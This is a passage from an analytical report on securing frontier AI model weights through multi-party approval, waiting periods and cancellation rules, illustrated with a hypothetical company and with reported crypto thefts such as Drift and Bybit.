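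The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls this kind of rule dual authorisation. Its control AC-3(2), which Thiergart and colleagues reproduce in their draft SL5 standard, requires two authorised people to approve whichever privileged commands or other actions the organisation chooses. NIST attaches two warnings to the control.

Approval can fail if the two people involved collude, so NIST suggests rotating the duty. Suppose a dishonest engineer at Northmere has one accomplice among six possible approvers, and the system picks an approver at random. The chance of drawing the accomplice is one in six. But if the engineer can withdraw and refile the request, the chance rises to 1 − (5/6)⁴, or about 52%, within four attempts. The system should therefore send a repeated request back to the same approver.

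NIST also warns that waiting for a second approval may be dangerous when public or environmental safety requires an immediate response. Northmere could reduce this risk by requiring two people to load a model but only one to shut it down.

### What standards ask for and what developers report

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls for SL3, the first level that calls for multi-party authorisation. The controls are adapted from the NIST catalogue that contains AC-3(2) and address 31 attack routes that RAND considers highly feasible. RAND expects that a developer can introduce them in stages within six to 12 months. A separate RAND list of controls for model weights includes encryption and role-based access, which limits who can reach the weights, but a dishonest person with the right role could still act alone.

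The draft SL5 standard is more specific about who approves. It sorts staff into five sensitivity levels and requires at least one custodian from the top level to take part in any dual authorisation for an operation on the weights. These custodians go through interviews and reference checks, and the company screens them again every 13 months. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private companies can vet people well enough to stop the strongest states, which is one of their reasons for requiring a second person. The custodian rule also blocks operations on the weights whenever no custodian is available. If Northmere had two custodians and each was independently unavailable 10% of the time, this would happen 1% of the time.

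Two developers have publicly described similar controls. In *Frontier Model Security* (2023), Anthropic argued for two-party control over all systems used to develop and run frontier models. Nobody would have standing access to critical systems, and an engineer would ask a colleague for time-limited access and give a business reason. The stronger protections Anthropic announced in May 2025 included two-party authorisation for access to weights. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) described multi-party approval for access to storage that contains weights, with permissions that expire.

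These statements cover staff access. No frontier developer appears to have published a full procedure for proposing, delaying and possibly cancelling a transfer of weight keys. Some may have a private one, which outsiders can't assess. The best evidence on how such approvals fail comes from firms that hold digital assets, because their transactions are on public blockchains.

### Drift: approvals that did not expire

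Drift is an exchange on the Solana blockchain where people trade with borrowed money. A Security Council of five people controlled its most powerful settings, and any two of them could approve a change, with no waiting period before it took effect.

The attackers spent about six months preparing. The Record's *‘It reads like a spy novel’* (2026) summarises Drift's own investigation. People posing as a trading firm approached Drift's staff at a conference, met them again at events in several countries and deposited $1 million of their own money on the exchange. One Drift contributor copied a code repository the group had shared, and another downloaded an app from them. Either may have let the attackers in. Drift (2026) later reported that Mandiant, a security firm, had confirmed a link to North Korea.

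The attackers needed two council members to approve a transfer of control. A signed Solana transaction is normally valid for only about a minute, so an approval soon expires if nobody submits it. Solana's *Durable nonces* describes a feature that removes this limit, which helps people who sign on offline devices. The signer replaces the transaction's usual time-limited value with a durable nonce, a number stored in a special account, and the approval stays valid until someone changes that number. However, as BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026) explains, a signer cannot withdraw an approval unless whoever controls the nonce account changes the number.

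The attackers led two council members to sign such transactions in advance. The main events, all in 2026 and in UTC, were as follows.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 March | Four durable nonce accounts appear, two linked to council members and two controlled by the attackers |
| 27 March | Drift moves to a new council account because a member has changed, which makes the attackers' first set of approvals useless |
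| 30 March | A nonce account appears for a member of the new council, a sign that the attackers have two approvals again |
| 1 April, 16:05 | About a minute after Drift makes a routine test withdrawal, the attackers submit both signed transactions |
| 1 April, 16:06 | Large withdrawals begin |
| 1 April, about 18:10 | Drift tells users to stop depositing |
| 1 April, 18:31 | Drift pauses the exchange |

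c4lvin (2026), in *Reflections on the Drift Protocol Exploit*, reconstructed the takeover from blockchain records. The first transaction created a proposal to make the attackers the administrator and recorded one approval. The second added the other approval and executed the proposal. Quiver Crypto puts the two transactions one second apart.

Administrator rights did not let the attackers take customers' money directly, so they used a practically worthless token they had created in March. They had traded it with themselves to produce a price history near $1. As administrators, they made Drift accept the token as security for loans, chose the source of its price and raised the withdrawal limits. They then deposited the token and borrowed real assets against it. *Inside the Drift Exploit* (Choudhury, 2026) puts the first major withdrawal, worth about $155 million, at 16:06:09. The attackers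 made 31 withdrawals in about 12 minutes.

Two days later, BlockSec put the loss at $285.3 million by counting what reached the attackers' withdrawal account. Drift later listed stolen assets worth $295.7 million. Drift could still trace most of the money, and other companies had frozen or delayed some of it, but a developer could not trace leaked weights in this way.

### What the accounts of Drift disagree about

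Most accounts date the change of council to 27 March, including Protos' *Inside the $280M Drift hack*, which reports Drift's own timeline. Quiver Crypto gives 26 March. Drift's date is more credible because Drift made the change, though a day's difference barely affects the explanation.

It matters more whether the change removed an earlier waiting period. Choudhury writes that it did, and that the earlier delay was "typically 24 to 72 hours". BlockSec and c4lvin report that there was no delay at the time of the theft but don't mention an earlier one. TrendFlows' *A Six-Month Con, a Twelve-Minute Heist* contradicts itself by describing the new council as both "retaining" a zero delay and removing a delay of 24 to 72 hours. Choudhury works for a company that sells protection for shared accounts, and "typically" sounds more like common practice than a particular setting at Drift. His claim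 is therefore possible but unconfirmed.

If Choudhury is right, Drift removed its delay by moving to a new account with different settings. Northmere requires a wait before any cut to the waiting period takes effect, but that rule would not have prevented this if it applied only inside the old account. The device or service that holds the weight key should therefore enforce the delay itself, whatever software the key-holders use to approve transfers.

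It is also unclear how the attackers misled the two council members. BlockSec describes phishing or misleading signing requests and says the signers' keys were safe. Choudhury thinks the malware probably gave the attackers access or information that they used to compromise the signing process. A careful signer might have spotted a misleading request on their own screen, but if malware controlled the device, the screen might have shown false information.

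### Bybit: a screen that showed the wrong transaction

In February 2025, thieves took nearly $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit. *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with $280 million* (Garcia, 2026) calls the theft the largest crypto attack in history and attributes it to North Korea. Bybit kept the money in a shared account that needed several signatures, and its staff prepared and approved transactions on a website run by Safe, a wallet provider.

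Investigators hired by Bybit found that the attackers had altered the code of Safe's website so that it behaved differently for Bybit's account. The signers saw what looked like a routine transfer between Bybit's own accounts. The transaction they signed replaced the program that controlled the shared account, and the attackers used the new program to empty the account. The signers kept their keys on separate hardware devices, but the devices did not show the transaction in a form people could easily understand.

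Adding signers would have helped little if they had all used the same altered website. But at Drift, a higher threshold would have forced the attackers to mislead more people and hold on to their approvals without being noticed. Both groups of attackers obtained real signatures from the right people, so checking the signatures alone would not have revealed either attack.

### Four remedies, tested on both thefts

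After the theft, Drift announced that council members would use devices reserved for signing and check each transaction outside the main signing software. It also planned to disable durable nonces and add delays and real-time alerts for critical changes. The table shows how these measures, and a rule that approvals lapse when the membership changes, would have affected both thefts.

| Remedy | Would it have stopped the Drift theft? | Would it have stopped the Bybit theft? |
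|---|---|---|
| A separate display of the content | Probably, if the display was on a clean device and signers refused anything it could not explain | Probably, if signers had compared it with Safe's website |
| Approvals that expire within minutes | Not by itself, but the attackers would have had to mislead both signers at nearly the same time | No, because the attackers did not need to store approvals |
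| New approvals after a change of members | No, because the attackers obtained new ones within three days | No, because a change of members played no part |
| A delay with alerts | Probably, if someone noticed the proposal and could cancel it | Possibly, if someone checked the waiting transaction with other software |

Bybit's approvers could have used a second program on a separate device to decode the transaction and see that it replaced the account's code instead of moving money. That program would have had to get the transaction from the signing device, because Safe's website could have sent it a harmless one.

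Drift's case is harder because, on c4lvin's account, the second council member signed an approval before the proposal appeared on the blockchain on 1 April. A separate display could only have warned that the proposal's content was missing, and the member would have had to stop there. Northmere's approvals cover a hash of every detail of the transfer, so a display can obtain the full proposal, recompute the hash and stop if the hashes don't match.

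**Expiring approvals.** At Drift, the attackers had two working approvals by 30 March and used them on 1 April. Under Solana's normal limit of about a minute, both would have expired long before then. *Solana weighs durable nonce removal after Drift exploit* (Brooks, 2026) reports a proposal to remove durable nonces, which let approvals outlast that limit. The change would take effect no earlier than 5 May 2027, and only once a replacement was available, because exchanges and custodians use durable nonces for offline signing.

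Northmere's program, as described earlier, has a similar weakness. A proposal's identifier is a hash of the transfer and a salt, so an attacker can calculate it before filing the proposal. The attacker could spend months tricking four key-holders into signing approvals for that identifier, then file the proposal and submit all four approvals at once. The seven-day limit on collecting approvals starts only at filing, so it would not stop this. The 14-day wait would still apply, but the attacker could time it to start just before a holiday, for example.

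Northmere can fix this by having the service send each key-holder a new random number after the proposal is filed and requiring the approval to include it:

```
approve(id, number, signature):
    require caller is a key-holder who has not approved id
    require state[id] == PROPOSED and now < approve_by[id]
    require number was issued to caller for id within the last 10 minutes
    require signature covers id, number and the current list of key-holders
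    record the approval, the list and the time
    if id has 4 approvals, start the 14-day wait
```

An attacker can no longer collect approvals before filing, because nobody can predict the number. Ten minutes is enough to carry the number to an offline device in the same room, though a trustee who keeps the device in a bank vault would need longer. The change would not help against malware already on a key-holder's device, because the malware could wait for a real signing session and alter what the key-holder saw.

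**New approvals after a change of members.** Drift effectively required these, because moving to the new council account made the old approvals useless. But the attackers asked again. BlockSec suggests that the change may even have helped them, because council members expect unusual administrative requests at such times.

It is still worth having, because it stops a former key-holder's approval from counting after they leave. In the program above, each approval covers the list of key-holders at the time of approval. Northmere would also need to compare that list with the current one before executing the transfer, and cancel the transfer if they differ. It would then have to complete any pending transfers before replacing a key-holder, or restart them afterwards. To avoid the confusion that BlockSec describes, Northmere could announce each change in advance and tell key-holders to confirm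 any related request by phone.

c4lvin recommends delaying changes to core settings by at least 48 hours. With that rule, Drift's attackers would not have gained control until the afternoon of 3 April. The other three council members, or anyone watching the blockchain, would have had two days to notice a proposal to replace the administrator.

But the delay would have achieved nothing without an alert. Drift's public warning came about two hours after the takeover, when large sums had already left the exchange. No money would be missing during a waiting period, so someone would have to notice the proposal itself. c4lvin saw no sign that the change of administrator had set off an immediate alarm.

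The attackers moved stolen funds to other blockchains through several services. The safety system at one of them, Wormhole, delayed two transfers until late July, according to Drift. Those two transfers were worth about $5 million at the prices Drift used for its list of losses, or less than 2% of the total.

Bybit could not have delayed every transfer for days, because an exchange has to move money to pay its customers. But it could have delayed changes to the program controlling the account, which it would rarely have needed to make. The system enforcing the delay would have had to classify the transaction by what it did, because Safe's website presented it as an ordinary transfer. Someone would also have had to inspect the transaction with other software during the delay, because the altered website could have kept showing the false version.

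### When approvers cannot read what they approve

A display can show "make this account the administrator" in plain words, but some proposals at Northmere are harder to explain. When the company updates the software that may receive the data key, the key-holders approve only the program's measurement. Even if every device shows the right value, a non-executive director can't tell from it whether the program copies the weights.

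Northmere could give two engineering teams the source code and have each build the program separately. If both get the measurement in the proposal, the key-holders know that the measurement matches that source code. This check works only if building the same source code always produces an identical program, which engineers have to arrange in advance. The teams would also review what had changed since the last approved version, especially any code that handles readable weights, and report separately to the key-holders.

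The key-holders would then rely on the two teams, so an attacker could target the reviewers instead. Northmere should choose teams with different managers and separate computers, and record the teams' names in the proposal. If a team later finds a mistake in its review, the key-holders can still cancel the update before the 14 days end.

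## How long the waiting period should be

Northmere's 14-day wait has been an arbitrary choice so far. The right length depends on how quickly people can stop a bad transfer and what problems the delay causes.

### What has to happen before the deadline

The waiting period should be at least long enough for someone to notice a proposed transfer, work out that it is wrong, and reach enough people who can cancel it, and for those people to submit their objections. If it is shorter, the transfer will go through before they can stop it, even if someone notices the proposal quickly.

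In the attack on Northmere described earlier, the waiting period began at 02:10 on 5 April. Two key-holders objected that morning, but the third was travelling and didn't object until about 54 hours after the start. With a 48-hour wait, the attacker could have taken the weight key about six hours before the third objection.

Many blockchain organisations allow little more time than this. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) examined 48 decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), whose members typically vote with tokens that anyone can buy. In 24 of them, a program on the blockchain counts the votes and carries out the result. Nine of these 24 had no delay between approval and execution, and the others waited one to three days.

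Objections take longer to collect when an attacker controls more of the key-holders. Suppose each honest key-holder at Northmere responds independently, with exponentially distributed response times averaging one day. If all seven are honest, the third objection arrives after an average of 1/7 + 1/6 + 1/5 days, or about 12 hours. If an attacker controls four, all three of the others must respond, and the average rises to 1/3 + 1/2 + 1 days, or about 44 hours. Northmere should therefore plan for the second case. *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on DAOs, similarly warns about short voting windows, which may close before anyone reaches the delegates who vote for other members.

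### A simple model of a missed proposal

An illustrative model shows how much protection each extra day adds. Let *T* be the delay in days, *r* the fixed time key-holders need to judge a proposal, contact one another and cancel it, and *m* the probability that nobody is watching. If someone is watching, they take *τ* days on average to notice the proposal, and are equally likely to notice it in any given hour.

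A watcher must notice within the first *T* − *r* days, because the key-holders need the rest of the time to respond. The chance that a malicious proposal slips through is then:

```
P(missed) = m + (1 − m) × e^(−(T − r)/τ)     for T at least r
```

With *r* = 1 day and *τ* = 2 days, the results are:

| Delay | Missed if someone is always watching (m = 0) | Missed if m = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 37% | 43% |
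| 7 days | 5% | 14.5% |
| 14 days | 0.15% | 10.1% |
| 30 days | Less than 0.001% | 10% |

If someone is always watching, a second week removes nearly all of the remaining risk. But if there is a 10% chance that nobody is watching, no delay can bring the total risk below 10%. If that chance were halved to 5%, the total risk with a 7-day wait would be 9.7%, slightly lower than the 10.1% for a 14-day wait when the chance is still 10%.

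### How quickly people notice attacks on software

Some of the best data on how quickly people notice an attack comes from software projects that use other people's code. Because attackers sometimes publish a malicious release of a popular package, many projects now wait a few days before installing any new release, a practice called a cooldown. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026) found that a seven-day cooldown keeps out 40 of 41 malicious releases. *package managers need to cool down* (2026) describes an earlier review by William Woodruff, which found that eight of ten attacks had a window of opportunity of less than a week.

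Seven days is also the most common choice. Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, found it in 64% of the settings that had a general delay. This is weak evidence that seven days is right, because many projects added a cooldown only after a warning from an automated security checker.

These figures probably overstate how quickly a private company would notice an attack. They cover only attacks that somebody eventually discovered, and a popular package has many more users than Northmere has key-holders. Some of those users install a release at once and may discover the problem before others install it. *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects to cooldowns because people who wait rely on these early users. Northmere has no early users to rely on, and a proposal takes effect if its seven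 busy key-holders ignore it.

### Synthetify: nobody was watching

Synthetify, an exchange on the Solana blockchain, had fallen into debt after the exchange FTX collapsed, and its DAO had become inactive. In October 2023 an attacker filed ten proposals that looked identical and used their own tokens to reach the required number of votes. According to Blockworks' *DAO on Solana loses $230K after ‘attack proposal’ goes unnoticed* (2023), nine were empty, and the tenth sent about $230,000 to the attacker before other members noticed.

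*How to Hack a DAO*, by the security auditor Neodyme, describes a three-month attack in which the proposals were public. The attacker used spam to test whether anyone would react and to distract anyone who did. In the model, *m* was close to 100%, so a waiting period a few days longer would have made little difference.

A month later, an attacker tried something similar on another inactive DAO, Indexed Finance. This time somebody tipped off a person connected with the project, and opponents defeated the proposal by about $90 worth of tokens, according to Blockworks' *Blackmail thwarts $90K ‘hostile governance attack’ on DAO*. The tipster had allegedly tried to blackmail the attacker first. A company can't count on getting a tip like this.

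Someone given the job of cancelling bad proposals may not check them. Pahari and colleagues describe a successful attack on Yuan Finance, where someone had a veto but didn't use it. After the Synthetify theft, Solana's co-founder Anatoly Yakovenko recommended councils with a veto. Asked whether a council would have noticed the proposal used in the theft, he answered that its members should be paid to pay attention.

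People also pay less attention to a proposal when it is repeated. In July 2024 attackers put three malicious proposals to a vote at Compound, a blockchain lender. The first two failed, but fewer people voted against each new attempt. The third narrowly passed, and Pahari and colleagues found that about 82% of the votes for it arrived in the last 34 minutes. Northmere starts its waiting period at the fourth approval, so late approvals can't use up the time for objections. But its key-holders could still tire of a proposal that an attacker keeps filing.

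Northmere could limit each key-holder to one open proposal at a time, which would reduce spam. It could also start the 14-day wait only after five of the seven key-holders have confirmed reading the notice. An attacker with four stolen credentials would then need a confirmation from at least one honest key-holder, who could alert the others. But three absent key-holders could delay a legitimate transfer.

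Attackers can also choose when to act. *Cardano's Voltaire Governance* (2026), a research programme for another blockchain, lists holidays and weekends as exploitable periods and includes the question of whether delays that adapt to participation would help. At a company that closes between Christmas and New Year, a 14-day wait beginning on 20 December might contain only four or five working days. Northmere could count ten working days instead of 14 calendar days.

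### Compound: a repair had to wait

Three years before that attack, a delay had hurt Compound, a lender that rewards its users with a token called COMP. Any change to its program had to go through a review, a vote and a timelock, which together took seven days. Blockworks' *Leading DeFi Protocol Compound Leaked Over $100 Million in Rewards* explains that the process was meant to stop anyone from rushing malicious code through.

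An update that took effect on 29 September 2021 contained a bug that let some users claim far more COMP than intended, even though several community members had checked the update and no voter had opposed it. According to Compound (2021), someone filed a proposal within hours to switch off the rewards. That proposal passed, but its author cancelled it on 6 October because it would have broken other companies' software. A different repair took effect on 8 October, nine days after the faulty update.

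The losses grew in the meantime. BNN Bloomberg's *DeFi platform's mistaken token giveaway climbs to $160 million* reports that another 202,472.5 COMP went out on the first weekend, worth about $64 million at the following Monday's price. A repair within three days might have prevented this. By mid-October, users had returned about 163,000 COMP, and about 200,000 were still missing.

Tally, which publishes a newsletter on blockchain governance, wrote that the long process had "significantly hampered" the response. It acknowledged that delays protect users from malicious changes, but suggested a faster track that would require a higher approval threshold.

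The original error got through the waiting period because the people who looked at the update did not see it. A longer wait might have given them another chance, but it would also have applied to the repair and delayed it further. Software projects face this conflict whenever they use a cooldown. *on dependency cooldowns* (2025) objects that waiting also delays security patches, and Tanaka and colleagues found a few projects that exempt critical libraries, such as cryptographic ones, for that reason.

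### Balancing the risk against the cost

The model can include this cost. Let *q* be the chance that a proposal is malicious, *L* the loss if a malicious one succeeds, and *c* the cost of each day of waiting. The expected cost of one proposal is:

```
cost(T) = q × L × [m + (1 − m) × e^(−(T − r)/τ)] + c × T
```

Another day is worth waiting as long as it removes more expected loss than it costs. At the best delay, *T\**, the two are equal:

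```
q × L × (1 − m)/τ × e^(−(T* − r)/τ) = c

T* = r + τ × ln( q × L × (1 − m) / (c × τ) )
```

Suppose one proposal in 1,000 is malicious, the loss would be $1 billion, and each day of waiting costs $20,000. With *m* = 10%, *r* = 1 and *τ* = 2, the best delay is 1 + 2 × ln(900,000 / 40,000), or 7.2 days. The expected cost is about $285,000 per proposal, compared with $1 million with no delay.

| Change to the example | Best delay |
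|---|---|
| None | 7.2 days |
| A loss of $10 billion | 11.8 days |
| An average of 4 days to notice | 10.7 days |
| A 50% chance that nobody is watching | 6.1 days |
| A cost of $200,000 a day | No delay |

In the last row, the formula gives a delay of 2.6 days, but the total cost would be about $1.02 million, slightly more than with no delay. A company should therefore always check whether the formula's delay would cost less than no delay. In the row above, the best delay is shorter because waiting achieves less when nobody is watching, and the sensible response is to improve the monitoring. In the original example, reducing *m* from 10% to 1% would save about $86,000 per proposal.

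Nobody can estimate *q* or *L* well. Developers have not published records of attempted takeovers of weight keys, and the harm from a leak depends on the model and the thief. The chance of a malicious proposal also depends on the cost of filing one. DL News reports that an attacker spent roughly $1,800 on tokens to put an "Admin Migration" proposal to a vote at Moonwell, another blockchain lender.

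Both numbers are inside a logarithm, so getting either wrong by a factor of ten changes the waiting period by only 4.6 days. The waiting period is more sensitive to the time to notice, which Northmere can measure by filing practice proposals without warning. These drills would also give a rough value for *m*, though a real attacker would pick a worse day than average.

The formula assumes that the delay doesn't affect how carefully people approve proposals, but it might. *Proposal 16*, a draft for a DAO by HenryE and Prophet, suggested a delay of 3 to 5 days so that members could pass a second proposal to stop a bad one. It also asked whether members would then let bad proposals through, expecting to revoke them later. If Northmere's approvers started to think this way, a longer wait would raise the chance of a bad transfer reaching the queue.

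### Longer waits for graver decisions

A single delay for everything will be too long for some transfers or too short for others. *Democracy for DAOs* (2025) found that proposals classed as critical took significantly longer in the Internet Computer DAOs it studied, probably because their voting periods are longer. But fewer than 10% of the software settings that Tanaka and colleagues examined had separate delays for different sizes of update. In those that did, the typical delays were 21 days for major updates, 7 for minor ones and 3 for small fixes, and some projects later dropped the distinction. Northmere should probably use only a few different delays.

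Some proposals need a longer wait because people take longer to judge them. If checking a partner's data centre takes 15 days, a 14-day wait gives no protection, even if someone notices the proposal in the first minute. A larger possible loss is the usual argument for a longer wait, but it is a weaker one, since in the model ten times the loss adds only 4.6 days.

The table shows how long each wait must be to keep the chance of a miss at 0.15%, assuming someone is always watching and takes two days on average to notice. The response times are illustrative.

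| Proposal | What key-holders need to check | Response time | Wait | Can Northmere undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace one key-holder | The new person's identity and credential | 1 day | 14 days | Usually |
| Replace all seven | Seven identities and credentials, in person | 8 days | 21 days | Only if the new group agrees |
| Export a readable copy of the weights | The recipient's site, staff and legal position | 15 days | 28 days | No |
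| Publish the weights | Independent tests of the final model | 29 days | 42 days | No |

Northmere should keep the first wait at the full 14 days, because even a routine replacement of one key-holder could be a takeover attempt. An attacker who already controls four key-holders could use the replacement to gain a fifth, which is enough to defeat a cancellation.

Attackers will also look for a faster route to the same result. If the holder of the weight key could export a readable copy, an attacker would avoid the 28-day wait for exports by proposing a new holder, which takes only 14 days. The system must block exports by everyone, including the current holder, until an export proposal has gone through. A proposal that falls into two grades should take the longer wait.

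Northmere can shorten some of these waits by starting the checks earlier. If independent testers receive the final model three weeks before the company files a proposal to publish it, the response time falls from 29 days to 8 and the wait from 42 days to 21. But the people who can cancel must trust those early tests, and any later change to the file would restart the wait.

### When models age quickly

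Fast progress in AI makes some of these delays matter more. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which leading open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. In the institute's 2025 tests, the gap was six to ten months. The tests mostly concern cybersecurity, so the gap may differ in other areas. A 42-day wait before publication would use up between a fifth and a third of a four-to-seven-month lead. A wait before replacing a key-holder wouldn't delay users, because the old holder keeps working in the meantime.

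Commey argues that withholding a model delays only people who can't get a comparable one elsewhere. A foreign intelligence agency may steal one or use a rival's, while a small hospital's security team may have to wait. If attackers find substitutes faster than defenders, a long delay can give attackers an advantage. But publishing the model also helps less capable criminals who had no access before, so this is not by itself a reason for a quick release.

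Some developers give selected defenders early access, hoping that they will put protections in place before attackers catch up. Commey calculates the chance that this succeeds. If defenders finish at an average rate of *μ* a year, attackers find substitutes at a rate of *λ* a year, and the head start lasts *w* years, the chance is:

```
μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ) × w))
```

With his illustrative values of *μ* = 2.5 and *λ* = 0.95, a 14-day head start succeeds only 9% of the time, and a 90-day head start 42%. In a worse case, with *μ* = 0.5 and *λ* = 4, even a full year succeeds 11% of the time. Northmere's wait before publication would therefore do little for defenders, and nothing unless they could use the model during it. Its purpose is to let key-holders stop a mistake. If the company also wants to give defenders a head start, it needs a separate period based on how fast defenders work.

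These rates are assumptions. Commey lists six unmeasured quantities, including how long attackers need to find a substitute and how long defenders need to deploy protection. Actual release schedules vary too much to show how long the waiting period should be. OpenAI took 264 days to publish the largest version of GPT-2 after announcing it, while Moonshot took 11 days to publish the weights of Kimi K3.

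A leak of Northmere's weights also does less damage when a comparable model is already public, because a thief gains less from them, so a shorter wait may be reasonable. Northmere's newest unreleased model has no such substitute, so it needs the longest wait, even though that is when the company is most impatient to use it. Moving an older model to a shorter wait should go through the queue like any other cut in the delay. Otherwise, an attacker could shorten the newest model's wait by first declaring it obsolete.

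## Who can cancel, and who can act without waiting

Any three of Northmere's seven key-holders can cancel a transfer before it executes. Requiring fewer objections would make it easier to stop a thief, but it would also let a smaller group block every change the company needs.

### How many people an attacker needs

Let *n* be the number of key-holders, *t* the number of approvals a transfer needs and *c* the number of objections that cancel it. Suppose an attacker controls *k* key-holders, and all the others notice a bad proposal and object in time. The attacker can then do the following:

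```
force a transfer:       k ≥ t  and  n − k < c
block every transfer:   k ≥ c  or   k ≥ n − t + 1
```

The attacker can force a transfer by getting enough approvals and leaving too few honest key-holders to cancel it. They can block every transfer with either enough objections or enough key-holders who refuse to approve anything. The table applies this to Northmere, where four of seven key-holders must approve a transfer. The percentages are based on the same assumption as the earlier threshold calculations, that the attacker has an independent 5% chance of compromising each key-holder.

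| Objections that cancel | Needed to force a transfer | Chance | Needed to block every transfer | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | Less than one in a billion | 1 | 30% |
| 3 | 5 | 0.0006% | 3 | 0.38% |
| 4 | 4 | 0.02% | 4 | 0.02% |

If one objection is enough to cancel a transfer, a single stubborn key-holder can block every transfer. If four are needed, the power to cancel adds no protection, because an attacker with the four approvals leaves only three people to object. Requiring three objections instead of four makes a forced transfer about 30 times less likely and a total block about 20 times more likely. That is a good trade for the weight key, because theft is worse than delay.

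The cost is that an attacker with three or four key-holders can cause the deadlock described earlier.

The rule also fails against an attacker with four keys if one honest key-holder is unreachable for the whole 14 days, because only two honest holders are left to object. Requiring just two objections would allow for one absence but raise the chance of a total block to 4.4%.

### Limiting abusive cancellations

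If three key-holders cancelled every attempt to replace them, Northmere could change its rules to make this harder, but the same changes would help an attacker with four stolen credentials.

The mildest change is to make objectors give a reason. Others can then test a claim such as "the new credential doesn't belong to the head of security" with a phone call. The objection should count before the reason arrives, because someone who discovers an attack in the last hour has no time to write an explanation. A missing reason must not restart the transfer, or an attacker could get it through by cutting off an objector's email. Because an objection stands even without a reason, this requirement helps expose abusive objections but doesn't prevent them.

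Northmere could also limit each key-holder to two objections against the same transfer. An attacker with four credentials would then file the transfer three times. If the honest key-holders took two days to cancel each of the first two attempts, the attacker would have the weight key 18 days after the first attempt entered the queue. A limit on refiling would prevent this, but three obstructive key-holders could then block a legitimate transfer by filing and cancelling it themselves until they reached the limit.

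Requiring more approvals for a second attempt works better. If a cancelled transfer needed five approvals when refiled, an attacker with four would get only one attempt, and the honest key-holders would not have to keep objecting. The rule would have to cover every transfer of the same key for, say, 90 days, or the attacker could change the recipient and call it a new transfer. It should apply only if the cancelled transfer had already reached four approvals, so that nobody can raise the threshold by filing and cancelling a dummy transfer. Three obstructive key-holders could then block a good transfer by cancelling it once, but they could already block it by objecting every time.

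An outside reviewer could overrule a bad cancellation. But an attacker who controlled four key-holders would then need only the reviewer's help, and could spend months deceiving or threatening that one person. If two of three reviewers had to agree, this route would take six people, but the attacker could still use the original route, which involves no reviewers and takes five.

Barring people from vetoing their own removal makes sense where one person can cancel an action alone. Pybast, a developer commenting on OpenZeppelin's documentation, warned that a misbehaving canceller could cancel every action, including its own removal. At Northmere, no key-holder can cancel anything alone, so the ban would only help an attacker. An attacker with four credentials could propose removing one of the three honest key-holders. That person couldn't object, and the other two couldn't reach the three objections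 needed to cancel the removal. Requiring only two objections to cancel a removal would fix this, but any two obstructive colleagues could then protect a dishonest key-holder.

### Letting rival claimants answer each other

None of these rules helps Northmere's real key-holders replace stolen credentials while the attacker keeps cancelling. *Interactive Multi-Credential Authentication* (Maram, Kelkar and Eyal, 2024) studies a simpler version of this problem, in which a user and an attacker both claim the same account and the system gives each time to respond.

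In their model, a credential is safe if only the user has it, leaked if both the user and the attacker have it, stolen if only the attacker has it, and lost if neither does. A scenario gives the state of every credential. A mechanism's profile is the set of scenarios in which it picks the real user whatever the attacker does. One mechanism is better than another if it succeeds in every scenario where the other does and in at least one more.

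The main result is an upper bound on profile size, which three types of mechanism reach for any number of credentials. An earlier version, Maram, Kelkar and Eyal (2022), also states that these are the only maximal mechanisms for up to three credentials.

A symmetry argument gives the size of the bound. With *n* credentials there are 4ⁿ scenarios. In 2ⁿ of them, both sides have exactly the same credentials, so nothing distinguishes the user from the attacker. The rest come in pairs in which the two sides swap credentials, and a mechanism that picks the user in one must pick the attacker in the other. The most it can achieve is therefore:

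```
(4ⁿ − 2ⁿ) / 2
```

For an account with a hardware key and a password, this comes to six of the 16 scenarios. A system that decides immediately succeeds in three scenarios if it requires both credentials, three if it accepts either, and four if it requires only the hardware key.

A system that waits can succeed in all six by ranking the credentials. Anyone can claim with either one, but a claimant who shows the hardware key beats one who doesn't, and the password settles a tie. If a thief has copied the hardware key, the user wins by showing the password as well. If the user has lost the hardware key, they can claim with the password alone and win if nobody produces the key before the deadline.

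This works only if messages arrive within a known time. Mouallem and Eyal (2023), in *Asynchronous Authentication*, proved that interaction adds no security when delays have no limit. For every interactive mechanism, there is one that decides from a single set of credentials and succeeds in at least the same scenarios. Intuitively, a system that receives no reply can't distinguish a user who has no answer from one whose answer is delayed. They also point out that waiting is impractical for small payments and website logins, but a transfer of the weight key can wait, provided that an attacker can't cut off the key-holders for 14 days. Maram and colleagues recommend "sticky" messages for security notifications, which would help if an intruder in a key-holder's mailbox tried to delete the warning.

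Their model has one honest user, whereas Northmere has seven people who may disagree, so the result doesn't transfer directly. But it suggests a way out of the deadlock. If an attacker has copied four credentials and their owners still have them, the honest side can show seven credentials and the attacker only four. Northmere could make a proposal impossible to cancel if six key-holders have approved it and the proposal only replaces credentials. The real owners could then shut the attacker out.

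The new rule would also let an attacker who had copied six credentials replace the seventh. It would not help if four key-holders were dishonest, because the honest ones could present only three credentials.

### Lido: objections that lengthen the delay

The Lido service pools customers' ether, the Ethereum blockchain's currency, and earns rewards by using it to help run the network. Holders of a token called LDO vote on changes to the service. The customers, known as stakers, hold a different token, stETH, which represents their deposits. A system called dual governance lets stakers object to a change by locking their stETH in a special contract, and their objections lengthen the delay before the change takes effect.

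sam, pshe and colleagues (2024), in *Dual Governance mechanism design*, give the formula, in which *R* is the share of all stETH that objectors have locked:

```
delay = 0                                              if R < R1
delay = Lmin + (R − R1)/(R2 − R1) × (Lmax − Lmin)      if R1 ≤ R ≤ R2
delay = Lmax                                           if R > R2
```

LDO holders approved the parameters in Lido's *LIP-28* in May 2025. The delay rises linearly from 5 days (Lmin) when stakers lock 1% of the stETH (R1) to 45 days (Lmax) when they lock 10% (R2). At 2%, the delay is 5 + (1/9) × 40, or about 9.4 days, and at 5.5% it is 25 days. A separate minimum of 3 days applies even if nobody objects.

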